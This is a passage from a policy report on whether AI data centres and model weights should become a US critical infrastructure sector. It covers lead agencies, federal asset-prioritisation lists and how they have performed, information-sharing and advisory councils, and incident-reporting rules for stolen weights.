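| Montgomery, at the hearing | Data centres and cloud providers | Not mentioned | Not reported |
| American Security Project | AI data centres above a power threshold | Outside, though many copies sit in covered buildings | CISA |
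| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Models, computing sites, hardware and delivery | Inside | New assignment; an author favours CISA |

In a sector made up of buildings, better locks and staff checks would protect the weights inside, but a copy on an engineer's computer or at a smaller site would not be covered. The wider sector would make an agency responsible for weights wherever the developer kept them. It would also include open-weight models, which need protection against tampering but not against theft. Americans for Responsible Innovation wants CISA and the National Institute of Standards and Technology to classify AI systems by capability, use and potential impact before deciding which organisations belong in the sector.

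### Which agency should lead

CISA is the most common choice. Jessica Maksimov, co-author of the August proposal, told CyberScoop that AI needs an agency that can coordinate across departments, because AI will reach finance, energy and government services. CISA has that role by statute, and it already leads eight sectors by CyberScoop's count, or nine by Montgomery's. But its legal authority is weak, since most of what it offers companies is voluntary. It has also lost about a third of its staff under Trump, according to *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* (McKay, 2026).

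The Department of Commerce knows more about the models. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests them, and the National Institute of Standards and Technology, also part of Commerce, writes security standards that many industries use. The department also administers export controls, which give it binding power over sales of advanced chips abroad. In HSPD-7, Bush gave Commerce a supporting role, which included improving technology for computer systems and using the Defense Production Act to secure supplies. Commerce led the information and communications sector under PDD-63, but it has led no sector since HSPD-7, and it has little experience managing emergencies at physical sites.

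The Department of Energy's national laboratories run some of the world's most powerful supercomputers, and the department has guarded nuclear weapons designs for decades. It can also issue emergency orders to parts of the electricity system. Those orders could help keep an AI campus powered, but they would not let the department tell an AI developer how to store its weights.

The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, is the lead agency for the defence industrial base. It contains the National Security Agency (NSA), whose specialists know how foreign spies break into networks. The department can write strict security terms into its contracts, but a developer could avoid them by turning down military work. It would also be an odd choice to oversee AI services for banks and hospitals, where its contracts give it no authority.

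In practice the administration has spread the work across several agencies. *In turf battle over AI, U.S. spy agencies vie for more sway* (Zakrzewski, Nakashima and Tiku) described a sharp split over whether intelligence agencies should have a bigger role in evaluating AI models, at Commerce's expense. CISA, the Treasury and the NSA now share responsibility for setting up classified tests of models, according to the Brennan Center. The White House leads Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse for finding and fixing software vulnerabilities, with the Treasury, CISA and the Department of War as partners, CDO Magazine reported.

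CISA's role in these arrangements is uncertain. After Anthropic unveiled a powerful new model in April, Axios' *Funding cuts, political battles muddy Trump's response to Mythos* (2026) noted that CISA would typically take a leading role in working out how such a model could help infrastructure companies defend themselves. But *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that CISA was missing from the task force in November, and experts warned that the task force could have trouble dealing with infrastructure operators without it. Matt Hayden, the former homeland security official, told CyberScoop that any attempt to name a lead agency for AI security would start a bureaucratic turf war.

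CISA is the strongest candidate for data centres because it already leads both sectors they belong to. The choice is less clear for model weights, since Commerce understands the models, while the NSA and Energy have more experience countering spies. The food precedent suggests a split, with CISA leading on data centres and another agency on models. But weights and computing equipment share a building, so both agencies could be responsible for responding to a single break-in, and they would have to agree in advance which one the company should call.

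### Signs that point the other way

CISA's leaders have shown little enthusiasm for another broad sector. Nick Andersen, the acting director, described a shift from classifying whole industries as critical to focusing on the "crown jewels", the systems whose disruption would do the most harm (GovCIO Media, *CISA is Evolving How it Defines Critical Infrastructure*). He called AI a capability that depends on infrastructure, but said "the things that go into AI and make it work are probably critical", including data centres and communications. In October 2026 the agency adopted a strategy that focuses more sharply on threats to critical infrastructure and includes a year of service reviews (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CISA plans service review, sharper focus on critical infrastructure threats*).

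Under Andersen's approach, CISA could still protect an important data centre by treating it as a crown jewel within an existing sector. The approach is harder to reconcile with a sector that includes models and weights, because he considers them products of infrastructure rather than infrastructure themselves.

In August 2026 the White House dropped data centres and high-performance data storage from a list of critical technologies, as TechRadar's *The White House says it no longer considers data storage and data* reported. The list is part of a national security strategy for science and technology, and it guides research funding, work with allies and export policy. It is separate from the sixteen infrastructure sectors, so the change neither removed a protection from data centres nor ruled out a sector for them. The new strategy still covers data storage and security under a broader heading,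 and it names AI among its "transformative emerging technologies".

### The British designation

The United Kingdom made data centres critical national infrastructure on 12 September 2024, its first such designation in almost a decade. Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, wanted to protect the data and services that data centres support from cyberattacks, IT failures and extreme weather, and to reassure companies thinking of investing in Britain. The government promised a dedicated team of officials to watch for threats, priority access to the National Cyber Security Centre and help coordinating emergency services after an incident.

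As in the US, the label imposed no new duties on companies. New duties required legislation, and ministers introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill fourteen months later. As introduced, the bill covered data centres with a capacity of at least one megawatt, or ten megawatts if they served only their owner's business. Operators would have to manage security risks, report significant incidents within 24 hours and submit a fuller report within 72 hours. The technology department and Ofcom, the communications regulator, would enforce the rules.

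The British threshold is a hundredth of the one the American Security Project favours, so it covers many ordinary commercial sites as well as those built for AI. The British definition of critical infrastructure is also broader. It includes assets whose "loss or compromise" could significantly affect national security, while the American definition requires incapacity or destruction. Theft of model weights could plausibly count as a compromise. But the 2024 decision designated data centres, so British law offers no clear precedent for designating a model itself, wherever its developer keeps it.

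### Existing coverage and the advantage to large companies

One objection to creating a new sector is that existing sectors already do what it would do. Algeier's information-sharing centre includes data centre operators, cloud providers, chipmakers and AI companies, and it runs a special group for data centres. Its members already exchange information about attackers, and a new sector could make them split their time between two sets of meetings.

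Supporters of a new sector reply that shared responsibility has left nobody in charge. Montgomery pointed to an internal fault at Amazon's cloud service in October 2025 that disrupted AT&T, Delta Air Lines and the payment app Venmo, which belong to three different sectors. The government's task force on the technology supply chain, which brought together the information technology and communications sectors, expired in January 2026. The latest public plan for the communications sector dates from 2015. Algeier testified that CISA staff wanted to meet his data centre group to study how other industries depend on data centres, but the meetings did not happen because a government shutdown had sent those staff home.

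A new sector would not by itself fix any of these failures, several of which come from expired bodies, old plans and absent staff. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs told ClearanceJobs that Washington has a habit of "naming something critical without building the machinery needed to protect it". A subsector for data centres, like the one Johnson created for elections, would give them a clear place and their own council without requiring staff for a new sector. It would leave Congress or another agency to decide how to protect model weights.

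Naming a sector could also favour incumbents. Amazon, Microsoft and Google hold 63 per cent of the data centre market, according to CyberScoop, and large companies can most easily spare staff for the committees that shape security standards. Any fixed compliance cost would also take a larger share of their smaller rivals' revenue. If compliance cost $10 million a year, that would be 0.02 per cent of revenue for a company with sales of $50 billion, but 5 per cent for one with sales of $200 million.

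The American Security Project argues nearly the opposite. It says today's disjointed and overlapping rules slow construction and concentrate the market, and it expects a single federal framework to lower the barriers. Such a framework would help smaller companies only if it replaced the existing rules. Adding a sector to NSM-22 would not cancel a state law or another agency's requirement, so at first companies could face one more layer of rules.

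A size threshold for designation would spare small operators any new duties, but it could deny them the benefits. Hayden and CyberScoop say designation gives operators access to incident response, security software and tailored threat intelligence, often free of charge. If only sites above 100 megawatts qualified, the richest companies would receive help that their smaller competitors had to buy. CISA could avoid this by offering its services to every AI data centre, and Congress could limit any binding duties to the largest.

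## The national plan and the list of critical assets

After naming a sector and a lead agency, officials must still decide which sites to protect first. In HSPD-7, President Bush told them to do this by writing a national plan and by identifying and ranking assets. The plan was late, and many officials who received the later lists made little use of them. A list of AI assets would run into the same problems. Model weights would pose another, because the method was designed for assets that have an address.

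### The plan and its three editions

The White House gave the Secretary of Homeland Security one year to write a plan with national goals, milestones and main initiatives. Under paragraph 27 of HSPD-7, it had to include:

- a strategy for identifying, ranking and protecting infrastructure, including how the department would work with other agencies, states, companies and foreign governments;
- a summary of the work needed to set priorities, reduce vulnerability and coordinate protection;
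- a summary of plans for sharing information and sending threat warnings to states, localities and companies;
- links to other federal emergency plans.

Paragraph 14 also required the Secretary to set uniform methods for managing risk within and across sectors. Officials needed these methods to compare the risk to a dam, for example, with the risk to a bank.

The department missed the December 2004 deadline. It issued an interim plan in February 2005 and a draft that November, then released the final National Infrastructure Protection Plan on 30 June 2006. This first edition set out responsibilities, a common method for managing risk, and a national inventory of assets to support that method. According to *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2022), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the 2009 edition put more emphasis on resilience. The 2013 edition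 brought physical security and cybersecurity into one framework.

CISA told the auditors in November 2021 that it was updating the plan, but in March 2026 the Congressional Research Service was still using the 2013 edition to describe the sectors. In NSM-22, the White House called for a national risk management plan every two years.

Under the national plan, lead agencies and companies wrote a separate plan for each sector, describing its assets and adapting the common method to its industry. The sector plans are not binding, but when CISA drafted a rule on reporting cyber incidents in 2024, it used the descriptions in them to help decide which companies the rule should cover. The description of an AI sector in a voluntary plan could similarly help determine which companies a future rule covers.

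### The six steps of the planning cycle

The plan's method for managing risk is a cycle:

1. **Set goals.** Officials and owners agree what protection should achieve, such as keeping a city's water running after an attack.
2. **Identify assets.** They make an inventory of the sites and systems that could matter.
3. **Assess risk.** Analysts estimate how likely an attack or accident is, how well the asset would withstand it, and what its loss would do.
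4. **Prioritise.** They compare the results, then rank possible protective measures by how much risk each removes for its cost.
5. **Act.** Owners and agencies put the best measures in place, such as barriers, guards or spare equipment.
6. **Measure.** They check whether the risk has fallen, and start again.

The Congressional Research Service's *Risk Management and Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2007) describes the third step as combining information on threat, vulnerability and consequence. In symbols, risk is a function of the three:

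R = f(T, V, C)

In the simplest version of the calculation, analysts multiply threat (T), vulnerability (V) and consequence (C). T is the chance that someone attacks in a given year, V is the chance that the attack succeeds, and C is the loss if it does. Suppose a refinery faces a 2 per cent chance of attack each year, an attack would succeed half the time, and success would cost $10 billion. The expected loss is 0.02 × 0.5 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. A fence that halved the chance of success would cut the expected loss by $50 million a year, which officials could compare with the fence's price.

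The product is only as accurate as the estimates being multiplied. Attacks on refineries are too rare to give reliable frequencies, and attackers respond to defences. If one refinery builds a fence, the threat to its neighbour may rise, so analysts cannot treat the three terms as independent.

The last step has also been weak. In fiscal years 2009 to 2011 the department carried out 2,195 security surveys and 655 vulnerability assessments at infrastructure sites. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, GAO tried to match them to the department's high-priority assets but found definite matches for only 135 surveys and 44 assessments, partly because the two databases recorded sites inconsistently. The department could not tell how much of its effort was reaching the sites it considered most important.

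### From 160 assets to 77,069

The department began listing assets in 2003, before Bush signed HSPD-7. During the invasion of Iraq, its staff picked 160 sites whose loss could cause mass deaths or severe economic damage, and the Secretary asked governors to protect them. After Congress pressed for a ranked list, the department asked the states for more entries in 2003 and 2004.

| Date | List | Entries |
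|---|---|---|
| Mid-2003 | Sites to protect during the Iraq war | 160 |
| Late 2003 | Protected Measures Target List | 1,849 |
| February 2004 | Combined national list | 28,368 |
| January 2006 | National Asset Database | 77,069 |
| Fiscal year 2009 | Priority list | More than 3,000 |
| Fiscal year 2011 | Priority list, under new criteria | Fewer than 2,000 |
| May 2021 | Priority list | 1,404 |

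The DHS Office of Inspector General reviewed the database in *Progress in Developing the National Asset Database* (2006) and found entries for Old MacDonald's petting zoo, a groundhog zoo, a bean festival and the Mule Day Parade. The database marked 11,018 entries as nationally significant and 32,631 as not nationally significant, and left the rest undecided. Indiana had 8,591 entries, more than any other state and about 50 per cent more than New York. California listed the Bay Area's whole rail transit system as one asset, while New York listed 739 subway stations. New Mexico accounted for 73 per cent of information technology entries.

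Vague instructions caused much of this. In 2003 the department asked states to consider anything whose loss would be catastrophic, with little further guidance. The 2004 request improved on this by setting thresholds for many kinds of asset, such as 2,000 megawatts for a power plant, and telling states which details to supply, including latitude and longitude. But for data centres it asked only for "major primary data storage and processing facilities", leaving each state to decide what "major" meant. The department also encouraged states to send anything they thought important, and it kept everything they submitted except duplicates.

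Department officials replied that critics had misunderstood the database. They called it an inventory from which they drew shorter lists of critical assets, and said they had a separate list of about 2,200. Robert Stephan, the assistant secretary in charge, compared the database to a phone book. He argued that if al-Qaeda attacked a dozen convenience stores, officials would need to know where the others were.

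The Congressional Research Service pointed out that on this reasoning the database was far too short. It listed 127 petrol stations, while the country had more than 167,000. The database was too incomplete to be an inventory, and it also contained too many irrelevant entries to be a list of priorities. The inspectors also warned that staff would waste time filtering out the same irrelevant entries for every analysis. They found that grant managers made little use of the data in 2005 because many did not know it well enough or did not trust it.

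### The priority list after 2007

In 2007 Congress required the department by law to keep an inventory, the National Asset Database, and a separate, classified priority list of the systems and assets whose loss would cause national or regional catastrophe. The department had to update both every year, consult state officials on the guidelines for collecting data, and report to Congress.

The department already had a programme for ranking assets, begun in 2006, and used it to produce the new list. As GAO's *Critical Infrastructure Protection* (2013) explains, the list has two tiers. Level 1 is for assets whose loss could do harm on the scale of Hurricane Katrina or the attacks of September 2001. Level 2 originally used measures of capacity, such as how many passengers a transit system carried, which made sectors hard to compare. In 2009 the department replaced those measures with the four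 consequences it already used for Level 1, but with lower thresholds:

- **Prompt deaths**, which follow immediately and directly from the event. Injuries and later illnesses do not count.
- **Economic loss** in the first year, including the cost of replacing the asset and the losses of those who depended on it.
- **Length of mass evacuation** of an urban area's permanent residents.
- **Severe degradation of national security capabilities**, which has no separate thresholds for the two levels.

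An asset normally has to pass the threshold for two of the four. The government does not publish the exact thresholds.

The department soon made exceptions. A collapse of the financial system would cause few immediate deaths and no mass evacuations, so from 2010 an asset could qualify for Level 2 on economic loss alone if the loss met the Level 1 threshold. An asset could also qualify because of a specific, credible threat, whatever the potential consequences. The department gave food and agriculture special criteria because one infected animal could start a national outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. Those criteria more than doubled the sector's entries, but the assets on the list changed so much from year to year that the department began to reconsider the criteria.

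By May 2021 the list held 1,404 assets, 88 of them in Level 1. When GAO interviewed the list's intended users, nine of 12 CISA field advisers and all ten other stakeholders questioned its relevance. No more than 14 of the 56 states and territories had sent updates in any year since 2017. One adviser called the estimates of consequences "a total guess". Water officials found the list unhelpful before a major hurricane in 2017 because it could include a hospital but omit the water system that kept the hospital open.

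CISA officials found some value in the list. When a hurricane approaches, they search it for assets in the storm's path and ask regional staff to watch them. But they admitted that the method suits a single event in a single place. They gave the example of a large electrical transformer, which would not qualify for the list because losing one might do little harm to the grid. An attacker who found a flaw common to many transformers, however, could disable them together and cause a regional or national failure. For the same reason, the list would miss AI services that share one model or piece of software.

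### Ranking functions and organisations instead

In 2019 CISA published 55 National Critical Functions, which are services, public or private, whose failure would debilitate the country. It sorted them into four groups: "connect" (9 functions), "distribute" (9), "manage" (24) and "supply" (13). Analysts start with a function and work down to the assets it depends on. For example, they trace "supply water" to public water systems and then to treatment plants. This approach would have identified the water system that the hospital needed.

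The framework also suits inference, because analysts could trace which functions rely on an AI service and whether another provider could take over. Model weights fit under "protect sensitive information", one of the functions CISA listed under "manage", since the theft of a model is a failure to do that. But analysts would still have to show that the theft was debilitating for the country, and CISA did not design the framework to tell a developer how to guard a particular file.

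The functions framework also had problems. Most of the stakeholders GAO interviewed were not involved in it, did not know about it or were unsure of its purpose. CISA had no available document explaining the framework's goals and how to achieve them.

In 2024, President Biden took a different approach in NSM-22, directing CISA to identify systemically important entities, meaning organisations whose infrastructure could cause nationally significant, cascading harm if it were disrupted or malfunctioned. The list was to guide where federal agencies sent help and applied risk requirements. It replaced a list of companies vulnerable to catastrophic cyberattack, which President Obama had required in section 9 of a 2013 executive order.

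If CISA listed an AI developer rather than its individual assets, the listing would apply wherever the company kept its models, but it would not identify what needs protecting. CyberScoop's *CISA is rethinking how it prioritizes risks and vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that in June 2026 CISA's acting director, Nick Andersen, cited the old section 9 designations as an idea that had not worked well. He said officials would congratulate a company on being a section 9 entity without telling it which of its functions mattered. He wanted to tell a bank, for instance, that its bulk payment system was vital and its local branch was not.

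That advice is harder to apply to an AI developer. CISA could rank the servers that handle military planning above those that run a free chatbot, but the same weights may be running on both. A thief who reached the lower-ranked servers could steal the whole model.

### A draft AI list

Suppose an official tries to put four AI assets on the priority list: a one-gigawatt training campus, the substation that feeds it, a plant that packages AI chips by joining processors and memory into finished modules, and a one-terabyte file of model weights.

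The real thresholds are secret, so this example uses invented ones. Level 2 requires 1,000 prompt deaths, $20 billion in losses or a one-month evacuation, and Level 1 requires 5,000 prompt deaths, $100 billion in losses or a three-month evacuation. The estimates in the table are also illustrative and assume that an attacker destroys the three physical assets and copies the file.

| Asset | Prompt deaths | First-year loss | Evacuation | National security | Result |
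|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training campus | 20 | $45 billion | None | Arguable | Level 2 if officials accept the security case |
| Substation | 0 | $8 billion | None | Only through the campus | Not listed alone |
| Chip-packaging plant | 30 | $150 billion | None | Probable | Level 1, or Level 2 on losses alone |
| Weights file | 0 | $5 billion | None | Arguable | Not listed |

The campus passes the economic threshold mainly because of the cost of rebuilding it, which makes up most of the $45 billion. The method counts this cost even if no member of the public loses a service. The campus also needs a second consequence to be listed, so whether it qualifies depends on how much the armed forces need the model being trained.

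Losing the **substation** causes less damage because the campus survives and only stands idle until the power returns. Under the method, a facility that falls short on its own is a "node", which officials can list as part of a system with the campus it feeds. The substation would have qualified more simply under the 2004 guidelines, which covered any substation that was the only source of power for a critical commercial facility.

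The packaging plant is the strongest candidate for the list because its loss would delay chip deliveries to many companies at once, the kind of cascading harm the list is meant to cover. This assumes that the plant is in the United States, but much of the world's advanced packaging takes place in Taiwan, where no U.S. state official can nominate a plant.

The weights file does not qualify, even though its theft might do more lasting harm than the loss of the campus. If a thief later used the model to plan an attack, any deaths would be neither prompt nor a direct result of the theft. The $5 billion is business lost to a rival running the copy. National security is the only criterion the file might meet, and an asset must meet more than one.

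Consequences alone also hide how likely each event is. Suppose the campus has a 1 per cent chance of attack each year and the file has a 50 per cent chance, and one attempt in five succeeds. Using the losses in the table, the risk formula gives:

Campus: 0.01 × 0.2 × $45 billion = $90 million a year

File: 0.5 × 0.2 × $5 billion = $500 million a year

With these invented figures, the file carries more than five times the risk of the campus, but only the campus could be listed, because the list's four main criteria measure only consequences, not threat or vulnerability.

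The exceptions could allow a weights file onto the list. A credible report that foreign spies were planning to steal it might justify an entry, or officials could write special criteria for AI, as they did for livestock. They would still have to specify its location. According to GAO's 2013 audit, the programme defines an asset as "a single facility with a fixed location", but a developer may keep the same weights at a training site, a backup store and dozens of inference sites. Listing all the sites as a cluster would not work either, because a cluster is a group of facilities that a single event can disrupt together, and a theft from one site leaves the others running.

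Police can use a dam's coordinates to find it, and officials can use them to see whether a hurricane is heading towards it. Knowing the location of one copy of a model would help guards at that building but would not protect the other copies. A list of every location would help thieves find the copies, so developers might resist handing it over. In 2006 the inspectors found that telecommunications and defence companies were already reluctant to share sensitive details with the department.

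### Keeping the list current

Infrastructure lists change slowly. The department took two and a half years to produce the first national plan. The second edition came about two and a half years later, and the third about five years after that. Between fiscal year 2018 and May 2021, states nominated 421 assets for the priority list, but the list grew by only 38. That pace suits dams and would probably be adequate for AI campuses, which take a year or more to build and don't move.

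Leading AI developers release new models every few months. If a developer replaced its best model every four months, an annual update would miss two of every three models. At that rate, the developer would have replaced its best model seven times while the department wrote its first plan.

Removing old entries would matter as much as adding new ones. CISA staff have found that states do not always report when a listed facility closes. A superseded model can sit on a server for years, and its value to a thief falls once anyone can download an equally capable open-weight model. An entry for a weights file would therefore need an expiry date or a regular review, preferably tied to the capabilities of publicly available models. A registry designed for models could handle this more easily than a list of places.

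### Thresholds in operations, power and capability

Instead of naming each model, officials could cover every model above a set threshold, such as a number of operations used in training. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, set a reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, and California used the same number in its 2025 law on frontier AI.

That figure is out of date. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of the AI developer Anthropic, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had used fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A list with that threshold would have left those models out, however capable they were. A threshold of 10²⁵ would include more of them, but also more models that don't need guarding, and officials would have to keep lowering it as better training methods reduced the computing a capable model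 needs. Officials would also need developers' own figures, because outsiders can often only estimate how many operations a company used.

Electrical power is a steadier measure for sites, and a campus cannot easily hide its connection to the grid. With the chips assumed earlier in this report, a 100-megawatt site could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 58 days, and a one-gigawatt campus in about six. But if the next chips did twice as much work per watt, a 50-megawatt site could match the older 100-megawatt one. Officials would therefore have to revise the power threshold every few years, about as often as they have revised the national plan. A company could also train a model across several linked sites that each fell below the threshold.

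A threshold based on measured capability fits weights best because it concerns what a thief would gain. Officials could cover any model that passed a test such as finding and exploiting flaws in well-defended software, however little computing went into it. They would have to replace the tests often as models mastered them. A model can also do better when users give it new tools, so its score at release may understate what a thief could do with it a year later.

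Timing is the harder problem because a thief can take a copy saved during training, before anyone has run the final tests. A capability threshold would protect that copy in time only if it applied to models that the developer expected to cross the threshold, so protection would depend on the developer's forecast.

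## What designation obliges companies to do

Placing an AI company in a designated sector, or putting one of its sites on a federal list, would not by itself oblige the company to do anything. Any duty to meet a security standard or report a break-in has to come from a statute. Designation gives owners a lead agency to call, a seat on a council, threat briefings and free security assessments. AI data centres already have access to most of these benefits because two existing sectors cover them.

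### What the label brings

| Consequence | Does the label bring it? | Statute involved |
|---|---|---|
| A lead agency | Yes | The 2021 defence authorisation act sets the agency's duties |
| A seat on a coordinating council | Yes | None needed |
| Threat briefings and assessments | Yes, if the agency has the staff | None needed |
| Confidentiality for information given voluntarily | It helps | Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002 |
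| Duty to report cyber incidents | Not alone, but it helps decide who is covered | Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 |
| Duty to meet a security standard | No | A separate law for each industry |

Each sector has normally had two councils. Companies and trade associations run the sector coordinating council, while the lead agency heads a government coordinating council of federal, state and local bodies. According to the Congressional Research Service, companies take part because they learn about threats from the government, receive analyses of national risk that few could produce themselves, and can talk to officials outside a regulatory setting. A company that does not take part loses these benefits but faces no penalty.

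CISA has one compulsory power that supports this voluntary work. Since 2021 it has been able to subpoena internet providers to identify customers whose critical systems are vulnerable to online attack. CISA then warns the owners, but the subpoena power does not let it order repairs.

The label can also gain legal force when another authority adopts it in its own rules. In March 2020 CISA issued advisory guidelines on which workers critical infrastructure needed during the pandemic. Some states made the guidelines binding by writing them into their rules on closing workplaces. A state could use a federal AI designation in the same way, to exempt data centres from a restriction or to impose one on them.

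Federal sentencing guidelines already allow longer sentences for hackers who significantly disrupt critical infrastructure, but they contain their own definition of the term, so a judge does not have to follow the list of sectors. Because the increase depends on interference or disruption, a hacker who shut down an inference network might receive it, while one who quietly copied model weights probably would not.

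### How companies share warnings

Much of the daily information sharing happens in information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs, which grew out of President Clinton's 1998 directive. Typically, a member that detects an attack sends its centre the technical details, such as a sample of malicious code or the internet address the attacker used. Analysts remove anything that identifies the victim and warn the other members. The centres also run exercises. The national council of ISACs had 24 members in July 2025.

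Designation as a critical infrastructure sector does not determine whether an industry has a working information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC). Food and agriculture companies formed an ISAC in 2002 but closed it in 2008 because too few of them used it. They then shared information through a group inside the information technology ISAC, and that group took the ISAC name again in 2023. The space industry founded its own ISAC in 2019, although space is still not a designated sector.

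The federal government can also withdraw its funding. In March 2025 the Trump administration cancelled half of the remaining year's budget for the centre serving state and local governments. *A Milestone Moment for the MS-ISAC Community* (Kizzee, 2026) reports that the centre began charging for membership and passed 5,000 members in the first half of 2026. This shows that many governments value the service enough to pay for it, though it had far more members when it was free.

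The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an information sharing and analysis centre (ISAC) for AI. The Department of Homeland Security would lead it, working with the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the national cyber director. The centre would share information about AI security threats across the critical infrastructure sectors, so it would serve banks and utilities that use AI at least as much as the developers who guard the weights.

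There is no clear public sign that the AI centre has opened. Other bodies do parts of its job. AI companies already belong to the information technology ISAC, and the White House's Gold Eagle clearinghouse deals with software flaws. CISA's strategic plan of October 2026 gives little reason to expect a quick revival. According to Geller (2026), in *CISA promises proactive critical infrastructure defense in new strategic plan*, the plan concentrates on supply chains and dependence on outside suppliers, and mentions AI only briefly.

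### Protection for what companies disclose

A company that tells the government about a weakness risks the information reaching a competitor, a regulator or someone who wants to sue. Congress tried to remove that risk in the Critical Infrastructure Information Act of 2002. The Act created a programme under which a company voluntarily submits information and asks for protection. If Homeland Security accepts the request, officials may not release the submission under freedom of information laws, and neither regulators nor litigants may use it against the company without its consent. An official who knowingly leaks the information can go to prison for up to a year.

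The protection covers only the submission, not the underlying facts, so a regulator who finds the same weakness during an inspection can still act on it. The information must also concern the security of critical infrastructure. A data centre operator can easily show this for backup power, but a developer describing how it stores model weights might have to argue the point. Designating AI models as critical infrastructure would remove that doubt, which is one of the few legal advantages designation would give to weights directly.

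A separate law, the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, protects companies from liability when they share technical information about cyber threats with one another or the government. It applies whether or not a company belongs to a designated sector, so it already covers an AI developer that gives a rival technical details of how thieves broke in.

The 2015 law may not last. It expired in September 2025. Congress revived it that November and has since extended it for short periods. The protections now run until 11 December 2026, as DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*. Banks, utilities and other industries want an extension to 2035. According to Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026), Senator Rand Paul, who chairs the homeland security committee, insists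 that any long renewal include a provision on speech.

### The end of confidential meetings, and their return

Companies also need a way to advise the government together. The Federal Advisory Committee Act normally requires an agency that seeks advice from an outside group to announce the group's meetings, open them to the public, balance the group's membership and keep public records. A council could hardly discuss which substations are easiest to sabotage under those rules.

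In 2006 the Department of Homeland Security used a power in its founding statute to create the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council (CIPAC), which was exempt from the Federal Advisory Committee Act. The exemption let sector councils meet officials privately and at short notice. A former CISA official pointed out in CyberScoop's *ANCHOR-CI could fix 20 years of broken government-industry collaboration* that it never shielded records from freedom of information requests, although many people believed it did.

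The department terminated CIPAC in March 2025 as part of wider cuts to advisory bodies. It also closed its AI Safety and Security Board, where the heads of leading AI companies had advised the department. Companies could still speak to agencies individually, but the sector councils could no longer give joint advice in private. The oil and gas industry stopped passing on the findings of its cyber working group, according to FDD's *Washington Aims To Get Cyber Collaboration Back on Track* (2026). Smart Cities Dive noted that several industry representatives had told Cybersecurity Dive their sectors had stopped discussing some sensitive issues with the government.

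A replacement took almost 16 months. On 1 July 2026 the department published a notice establishing the Alliance of National Councils for Homeland Operational Resilience – Critical Infrastructure (ANCHOR-CI). It allows four kinds of council:

- sector councils, much like the old ones;
- cross-sector councils for threats or dependencies that affect several sectors;
- industry councils for businesses that do not fit neatly into one sector;
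- regional councils, which reflect the administration's wish to give states more responsibility.

Under CIPAC, industries chose their own representatives. CISA's director now approves every member and can remove any of them. This could bring in people an established council would have kept out, but it also gives the government control over who advises it.

Sources disagree about whether ANCHOR-CI keeps CIPAC's legal protections. FDD, the Washington think tank, wrote that it does. Smart Cities Dive and Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants* reported that the liability protections are missing. They may be referring to different protections. CyberScoop's *DHS to unveil replacement council for critical infrastructure cybersecurity* quotes the department's notice, which exempts ANCHOR-CI from the Federal Advisory Committee Act,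 so the councils can meet in private. Protection from lawsuits and regulators is separate, and if the 2015 law lapses, companies will still be able to meet in private but will have less legal protection for what they say.

ANCHOR-CI runs for an initial two years, and the department can renew it. Its industry councils offer data centres the forum of their own that several witnesses in Congress wanted, without creating a new sector. CISA could also form a cross-sector council on AI threats, as the former official suggested. AI companies would not be obliged to attend either kind of council.

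### Reporting a cyber incident

Congress moved beyond voluntary sharing in the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022. Once CISA's rule takes effect, a covered company will have to report a serious incident within 72 hours of reasonably believing one has occurred, and a ransom payment within 24 hours.

CISA's April 2024 proposal would cover companies in a critical infrastructure sector that exceed a size threshold, measured by revenue or number of employees. It would also cover smaller companies that meet criteria for particular sectors, such as some suppliers of information technology to the federal government. CISA estimated that the rule would cover about 316,000 organisations. Companies would have to work out for themselves which sector they belonged to.

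A large AI developer would probably already qualify as an information technology company, especially if it sold models to federal agencies. Designating AI as a sector would make that harder to dispute. The designation would then have a binding effect, although the obligation would still come from the 2022 act.

The duty to report incidents does not yet apply to companies, and for now only federal civilian agencies must report to CISA. CISA missed the October 2025 statutory deadline for the final rule and a later target of May 2026. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House on 1 October 2026 and that the review was still pending on 10 November. The final text is not public. *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules*, an October 2026 briefing from the law firm Wiley, lists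 unsettled issues, including which companies must report and which incidents they must report.

The penalty for failing to report is modest, and the act sets no fixed fine for missing the deadline. If CISA suspects that a company has failed to report, it can request information, then issue a subpoena, then ask the attorney general to enforce it in court.

### Whether stolen weights would count

If hackers stole a frontier model's weights, the company would probably have to report it. The 2022 act covers a "substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity, or availability" of a company's information system, and CISA used the same test in its proposal. A company can therefore have a reportable incident even if nothing stops working. The definition of critical infrastructure, by contrast, depends on the effects of a system's incapacity or destruction.

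Whether a company must report the theft of model weights still depends on how they were taken. If hackers reached the weights by compromising a cloud provider, the proposal would cover the theft more clearly, because it lists unauthorised access to non-public information gained that way. An employee copying the file without permission would probably be a reportable incident too, but the theft of a backup drive might count as an ordinary burglary that need not be reported. Distillation is the hardest case to fit, because a rival that trains its own model on answers bought through ordinary accounts has not broken into anything, even if it has violated the terms of service.

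The 72 hours also start only when the developer has reason to believe a theft happened. Suppose a thief copies a model on 1 March and the developer discovers the theft on 1 June. The developer could report it on 4 June and meet the deadline, although the thief would have had the model for three months.

In *Why Report Cyber Incidents Anyway?*, Healey (2026) wants policymakers to tie reporting rules to the public purposes they serve. For an outage, the main purposes would be to restore service and warn companies with the same weakness. For stolen weights, officials would want to identify the thief, find out where the copy is running and help likely targets prepare for its use. They would need to know which model was taken and what it can do, which a form designed for ordinary intrusions may not cover.

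Developers can use a voluntary form without waiting for the rule. CISA introduced a more detailed version in November 2026, with questions about hacking, malware and insiders, and companies that use it can seek protection under the 2002 act.

### Where binding security rules came from
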